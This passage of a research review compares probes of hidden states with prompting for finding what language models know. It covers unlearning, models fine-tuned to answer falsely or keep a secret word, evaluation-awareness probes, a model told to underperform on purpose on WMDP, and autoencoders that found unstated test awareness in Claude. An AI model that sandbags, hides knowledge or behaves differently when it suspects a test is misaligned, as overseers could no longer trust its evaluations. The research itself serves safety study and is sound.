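|---|---|---|---|
| Right option, school and university questions (MMLU) | 0.948 | 0.962 | 0.962 |
| Right option, common misconceptions (TruthfulQA) | 0.894 | 0.891 | 0.731 |
| Unsafe reply (BeaverTails) | 0.965 | 0.949 | 0.864 |
| Unsafe reply (Toxic-chat) | 0.886 | 0.875 | 0.836 |
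| Correct solution to a mathematics problem, after 128 tokens | 0.779 | 0.818 | 0.780 |

Within a model, replacing thousands of numbers with a few hundred angles reduces a probe's performance only slightly and sometimes improves it. Bakker and Louizos report that probes transferred between models keep, on average, at least 85% of their advantage over chance. For the mathematics problems, that is (0.780 − 0.5)/(0.818 − 0.5), or 88%. The averages include weaker cases, such as TruthfulQA with two options, where the same calculation gives 59%.

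The success on MMLU may be weaker evidence of shared knowledge than it seems. An accurate model usually chooses the right option, so a probe that detects its upcoming choice will also appear to detect the truth. Probes for the upcoming choice transferred almost perfectly on every dataset. Probes for the right option transferred worse to less accurate models. On TruthfulQA, they were near chance in Llama 3.2 3B, the least accurate of the six models, even though a probe trained on that model did well. Both results would follow if the transferred probes mostly detected the upcoming choice.

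A probe trained on one model can score poorly on another even when the second model has the information. When Bakker and Louizos applied a mathematics probe from another model to OpenAI's open model GPT-OSS-20B, the probe's AUC was 0.524, barely above guessing. A probe trained on GPT-OSS itself reached about 0.785. A ranking based on a single transferred probe would have put GPT-OSS last because GPT-OSS arranges the information differently from the model on which the probe was trained.

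## What do the two methods show about knowledge a model has been trained to forget or not to state?

After developers train a model to forget or withhold a fact, a probe can often still find information that the model no longer gives when asked. Asking different questions or retraining the model a little often gets it to give the information again.

The choice of method matters more here than in ordinary testing. A prompt tests only whether the model will give the information in reply to one request. Someone who has tried to remove private details or hazardous knowledge from a model needs to know whether the information is still there, because a different request or further training might bring it back.

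### Unlearning a class of images

Unlearning means training a model to lose specific knowledge. The results are easiest to judge in image classifiers, because researchers can train a second model without the unwanted pictures and compare the two.

*Erased, but Not Gone* (2026) applies unlearning methods to ResNet-18, an image classifier, to make it forget one of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. Four of the methods reduced the classifier's own accuracy on that class to about zero. A linear probe, trained on labelled pictures from all ten classes, still recognised 70.2% to 83.4% of the pictures in the forgotten class, down from 98.2% before unlearning.

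Some of the unlearned models' probe accuracy on the forgotten class comes from the labels used to train the probe. A probe of a model retrained without that class still scored 45.1% on it, because features learned from other classes partly separate it. The unlearned models kept 47% to 72% of the original model's lead over the retrained model.

### Unlearning in language models

In 2023, Eldan and Russinovich tried to make Llama 2 7B forget the Harry Potter books by fine-tuning it on text that replaced terms specific to the books with generic ones. This is much easier than retraining a large language model without every text that mentions Harry Potter. They had GPT-4 rate the model's continuations of Harry Potter passages for familiarity with the books' world, and the rating fell by 77%.

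Lynch, Guo and colleagues (2024) ran other tests on the same model in *Eight Methods to Evaluate Robust Unlearning in LLMs*. The unlearned model answered short trivia questions about the books better than the original Llama 2 and was only a little worse at choosing between two options. On easy questions, linear probes identified the right option as accurately in the unlearned model as in the original.

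The probes thus disagreed with the familiarity test but largely agreed with the trivia questions. Lynch and colleagues point out that a high familiarity rating requires text with Harry Potter terms, which the fine-tuning discouraged. When they fine-tuned the unlearned model on 8,000 sentences from the books, about a tenth of the text, its familiarity came close to the original model's. This result agrees with the probes but is weaker evidence, since 8,000 sentences can also teach a model about Harry Potter.

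WMDP is a set of multiple-choice questions about hazardous knowledge in biology, chemistry and cybersecurity. The 2024 paper that introduced it also proposed RMU, an unlearning method that shifts a model's hidden states for unwanted text away from their old values. *Do LLMs Really Forget?* (Reisizadeh, Ruan and colleagues, 2026) reports that RMU leaves a model with an accuracy of 31.2%, where guessing would give 25%, and that the method also does well under linear probing across the layers. By both measures, most of the knowledge seems to be gone.

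Reisizadeh and colleagues used a different kind of probe that writes out an answer. For each layer, they trained a copy of the model's output layer on 80% of the questions about the unwanted facts, then tested it on the rest. This decoder recovered more from the RMU model than that model's multiple-choice score would suggest, and more than it recovered from models unlearned by methods with higher multiple-choice scores. The decoder has a row of weights for every token in the vocabulary, so it is far more flexible than a probe that chooses among a few options.

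Another test used Llama 2 7B after it had been trained to forget a set of BBC news articles. When asked in what year Paul O'Grady hosted a stag party for Elton John and David Furnish, the model answered 2004 after unlearning with a method called NPO, while the decoder at layer 28 gave the correct year, 2005. For all the existing unlearning methods tested, decoders recovered more of the articles' wording than the model wrote, and in the last layers they also answered questions better than the model did.

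The table shows whether retraining supports the decoder results. Reisizadeh and colleagues fine-tuned each unlearned model for 75 steps on a small part of the forgotten material. The scores, from 0 to 100, measure how closely the model's continuation of an article matches the original and how many of an answer's keywords the model gives. SimNPO and SAM are variants of NPO. PARS, Reisizadeh and colleagues' own method, trains a model so that decoders can recover less from its hidden states.

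| Method | Continuing articles: unlearned | Continuing articles: retrained | Answering questions: unlearned | Answering questions: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 56.3 | – | 63.7 | – |
| GradDiff | 22.5 | 73.2 | 53.4 | 57.1 |
| SimNPO | 13.9 | 78.9 | 47.1 | 52.7 |
| NPO | 0.3 | 41.5 | 41.3 | 50.1 |
| SAM | 0.0 | 41.3 | 42.3 | 50.1 |
| PARS | 0.9 | 26.8 | 40.1 | 45.3 |

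The retraining results broadly agree with the decoder results, since wording that had almost disappeared from the outputs came back quickly. But GradDiff and SimNPO ended well above the original model, so retraining must have taught them something new as well as recovering what they already had. PARS regained the least of the articles' wording, as expected if decoders measure what is left to recover. On a second benchmark, about invented authors, PARS regained more than NPO, rising from 13.0 to 20.4 while NPO rose from 18.6 to 20.4.

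Prompting also gave ample evidence that the unlearned models still knew the articles' content. Every one in the table scored at least 40 on the questions, and models that could barely continue an article could still answer questions about it. When Reisizadeh and colleagues sampled 64 answers instead of one, their measure of leakage was 83 to 93 for the four existing methods in the table, close to the original model's 96.4. Some of this could be luck, because 64 guesses at a year will often include the right one. Testing a model that was never trained on the articles would show how much is luck, and also how much the decoder learned from its own training questions.

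### How an output layer can hide information

Reisizadeh and colleagues prove that hidden states can keep information that never reaches the output. Suppose that moving the hidden state in some direction $v$ adds the same amount $\lambda$ to every logit, so that $Wv = \lambda\mathbf{1}$, where $\mathbf{1}$ is a list of ones. For a shift of any size $a$,

$$W(h + av) + b = (Wh + b) + a\lambda\mathbf{1}$$

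The softmax cancels anything added equally to all logits, so the model's probabilities don't depend on $a$. A linear probe with weights $v$ can still read $a$ from the hidden state. In the terms used earlier, this information is concealed rather than miscalibrated, so changing the threshold would not recover it.

The proof shows that this can happen, but not that unlearning works this way. It applies to the last hidden state, whereas the decoder that produced 2005 used an earlier layer, so the later layers may have removed the year before it reached the output layer.

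In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) studied individual neurons and similarly concluded that, on the cybersecurity part of WMDP, most of the unlearning methods they tested appear to hide hazardous knowledge instead of removing it.

A probe can learn from its labels some of what the model has lost, but the design of the test can prevent this. *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models* (2026) uses artificial sequences in which several rules can express the same symbol, and fine-tunes a model on only some of the rules. The probe learns to identify symbols from those rules, and the test uses only the omitted ones. The probe can score well only if the model still represents the omitted rules, and does so in the same way as the others.

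### Models trained to answer falsely

Unlearning aims to remove an answer, but a model can also learn to give a false one in certain situations. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name Alice and to make systematic errors when it contained Bob. They made 96 models from eight base models and 12 sets of questions with two possible answers.

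They then trained linear probes only on Alice's prompts and tested them on Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the right answer and the answer the model is about to give are the same, so a probe could learn to detect either. Testing on Bob's prompts can reveal which one it learned, because the two answers can differ only there. At middle layers, the probes' outputs usually matched the truth, but at later layers they sometimes matched the model's false answers.

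To avoid picking a layer with the help of Bob's prompts, Mallen and colleagues used the earliest layer where the probe's lead over chance on Alice's prompts was at least 95% of its lead at the best layer. They measured success as the share of a gap that the probe recovers:

$$\frac{\mathrm{AUC} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}{\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Alice}} - \mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}}$$

$\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Alice}}$ comes from a probe trained and tested on correct answers in Alice's prompts. $\mathrm{AUC}_{\text{Bob}}$ comes from a probe trained on Bob's false answers in Bob's prompts. It measures how well those answers happen to correlate with the correct answers.

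The best probe recovered 89% of the gap. In a harder test, it trained only on the easiest quarter of Alice's questions and then judged the hardest quarter of Bob's. Its AUC was 0.79, compared with 0.53 for Bob and 0.87 for Alice, so it recovered about 75% of the gap. Results differed greatly from the average on some tasks, and some of these differences appear below.

| Question | Rule behind Bob's answer | Share recovered in the harder test |
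|---|---|---|
| Is the review positive? | Does it contain a word from a list of positive words? | 92% |
| Is the city in the Northern Hemisphere? | Is its longitude above zero? | 92% |
| Does one sentence imply or contradict another? | Does the second contain a word such as "not"? | 86% |
| Is the sum correct? | Is it the true sum with its first digit raised by one? | 81% |
| Is this the answer to the science question? | Does the answer appear in the passage? | 40% |

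These models may make probing look easier than it would be in other models. Fine-tuning taught each of them to give correct answers as Alice, so representing the truth remained useful. For sums, Bob's rule also requires the true answer, because the model has to work out the sum before it can check for the wrong first digit. That requirement can't fully explain the probes' success, since they did at least as well on reviews and hemispheres, where Bob's rule doesn't need the truth.

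Mallen and colleagues made only a small, restricted update to the weights of most of their models. When they updated all the weights instead, the best probe's share in the harder test fell from 76% to 69%. In one model, varying the wording of the prompts lowered the average across probing methods from 63% to 41%, though the best probe still reached 83%. A model trained only to give false answers, without also being trained to answer truthfully for Alice, would be a more demanding test.

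Prompts can also extract what a model has learned not to state. Cywiński, Ryd and colleagues (2025), in *Towards eliciting latent knowledge from LLMs with mechanistic interpretability*, trained a model to describe a secret word without ever saying it. Methods using only the model's outputs and methods using its internals both recovered the word. One of the internal methods, the logit lens, applies the model's own output layer to earlier hidden states, so it needs no labelled examples.

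### Does a model recognise that it is being tested?

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use, so researchers want to know whether models can tell the two apart. The simplest way to find out is to ask them. Needham and colleagues (2025) did this and concluded that models have "a reasonably good sense" of whether an exchange is real, according to Nguyen, Hoang and colleagues (2025) in *Probing and Steering Evaluation Awareness of Language Models*. The models' judgments correlated strongly with people's. But a question such as "Does this look like a test?" may suggest to the model that it is being tested.

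Nguyen and colleagues used linear probes on Llama 3.3 70B to avoid this problem. Each probe is the difference between the average hidden states of two sets of texts. In one example, both texts ask whether the model is aware of being evaluated, then one continues with the option for "Yes" and the other with the option for "No". Training a probe can therefore involve asking the model the same question, but applying the probe to a new prompt doesn't.

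They tested the probes on prompts labelled as coming from testing or real use.

| Method | AUC |
|---|---|
| Probe chosen for further tests | 0.816 |
| Number of special characters in the prompt | 0.598 |
| Length of the prompt | 0.584 |
| Random directions | 0.517 |

The probe clearly beats these controls, but Nguyen and colleagues used the same prompts to choose its layer from 80 candidates, which probably raises its score somewhat. They didn't compare the probe with Llama's own answers, so the result doesn't show that probing works better than asking the model.

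Across four sets of deception tests, the probe classified 37% to 100% of the prompts as tests. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that such material may already seem artificial to models. But the percentages depend on a threshold fitted to other prompts, and the probe also gave test-like scores to real users' mathematics questions that resembled benchmark items. The probe may detect the style of a test even if the model has not inferred that it is being tested.

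The later *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reduces this problem by building its probe from 16 pairs of prompts that give the same task, framed once as a test and once as real use. In five of its six models, the probe worked best from the middle layers onwards. In the sixth, Nemotron3-49B, a probe at the last token was near chance in all but the first few layers. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) found that the best layer was typically just before the middle of the network across 35 open models from seven families. In three of those models, adding the probe's direction to the hidden states at a single layer hardly changed their behaviour.

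Nguyen and colleagues found something similar when they told Llama to do badly on purpose on 1,000 WMDP questions. Its accuracy fell from 58.6% to 15.6%. Guessing would have given 25%, so the lower score is evidence that the model recognised many of the right answers and avoided them. Adding the probe's direction recovered less than 5% of the lost accuracy, while adding a sentence to the prompt suggesting that the model was in real use recovered 83%.

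### Putting questions to a hidden state

A linear probe can detect only the property its training labels describe. *LatentQA* describes a more flexible tool, a language model trained to take another model's hidden states as input and answer open-ended questions about them. Questioning hidden states this way is close to zero-shot prompting, but training the tool requires hidden states whose contents researchers already know.

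Natural language autoencoders remove that requirement. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), who work at Anthropic, introduced them in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. One copy of the model, the verbalizer, turns a hidden state $h$ into a short text. A second copy, the reconstructor, turns the text back into a hidden state $\hat h$. Training rewards texts that make $\hat h$ close to $h$, and the measure of success is the fraction of variance explained:

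$$1 - \frac{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert h - \hat h\rVert^2}{\mathrm{mean}\,\lVert h - \bar h\rVert^2}$$

Here $\bar h$ is the average hidden state. Always guessing the average scores 0, and perfect reconstruction scores 1. After initial training on summaries of text, the autoencoders start at 0.3 to 0.4 and end at 0.6 to 0.8.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used natural language autoencoders to look for signs that Claude Opus 4.6 recognised a test without saying so. They translated the hidden states at 50 random tokens of each transcript into text and counted the model as aware if any of the 50 texts indicated that it was. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that the texts indicated awareness in 16% of runs of a test for destructive actions while coding, though Claude never mentioned being tested in them. They also did so in 26% of problems from SWE-bench Verified, a public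 coding benchmark, and in less than 1% of real conversations.

Counting a match on any one of 50 tokens makes false alarms more likely. If the tokens were independent, a false-alarm rate of 0.6% per token would flag 26% of transcripts. The low figure for real conversations shows that false alarms aren't that common in general, but coding tasks might produce more of them. In a closer control, the method flagged two of 50 real coding sessions, both about designing evaluations. The count also includes texts that only name a benchmark's format, and recognising a familiar kind of problem is not quite the same as suspecting a test.

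The translations can also be wrong. In one, the verbalizer quoted the phrase "Wearing my white jacket" from a prompt that didn't contain it. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were more often right than claims about details, and that true claims were more likely to recur at neighbouring tokens. They could check this only for claims about the input, because there is no text against which to check claims about what the model is inferring or planning.

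Šekrst and Geld (2026) argue in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that the training objective allows such errors because a text can identify the right hidden state while describing it wrongly, much as a wrong but distinctive nickname can identify a person. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues' own results partly support this. Deleting false claims related to the topic harmed reconstruction more than deleting unrelated ones, so some false claims do help to identify the hidden state. But paraphrasing the texts or translating them into French did little harm, which suggests that the two copies don't rely on a code hidden in the wording.

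A text can identify a hidden state without describing it well. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) reports that texts from a similar tool by Chalnev could be matched to the right hidden state among 1,000 candidates 95.7% of the time, but linear probes were better at classifying the same hidden states. In *Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (2026), Lek, Xia and colleagues tried to reduce false claims. Their version learns which range of hidden states fits a text instead of predicting a single one, which slowed the increase in invented claims during training.

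Translation is most useful when nobody knows which question to ask. Anthropic tested this with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that it had trained to have a hidden motivation behind dozens of odd habits, such as putting chocolate in every recipe. An automated investigator without access to the training data identified the motivation 12% to 15% of the time with the translations, and less than 3% of the time with other tools. Training a linear probe to detect the motivation would have required labelled examples of it, and choosing those examples would have required a guess at what the motivation was.

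In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (December 2026) sets out the Anthropic interpretability team's position that it has become more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy tools that inspect hidden states directly. A model's outputs and written reasoning may reveal less as models do more of their thinking without writing it down, and Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems that way. When Anthropic introduced the translations in May, it said it tries to confirm their findings by independent methods before fully trusting them.
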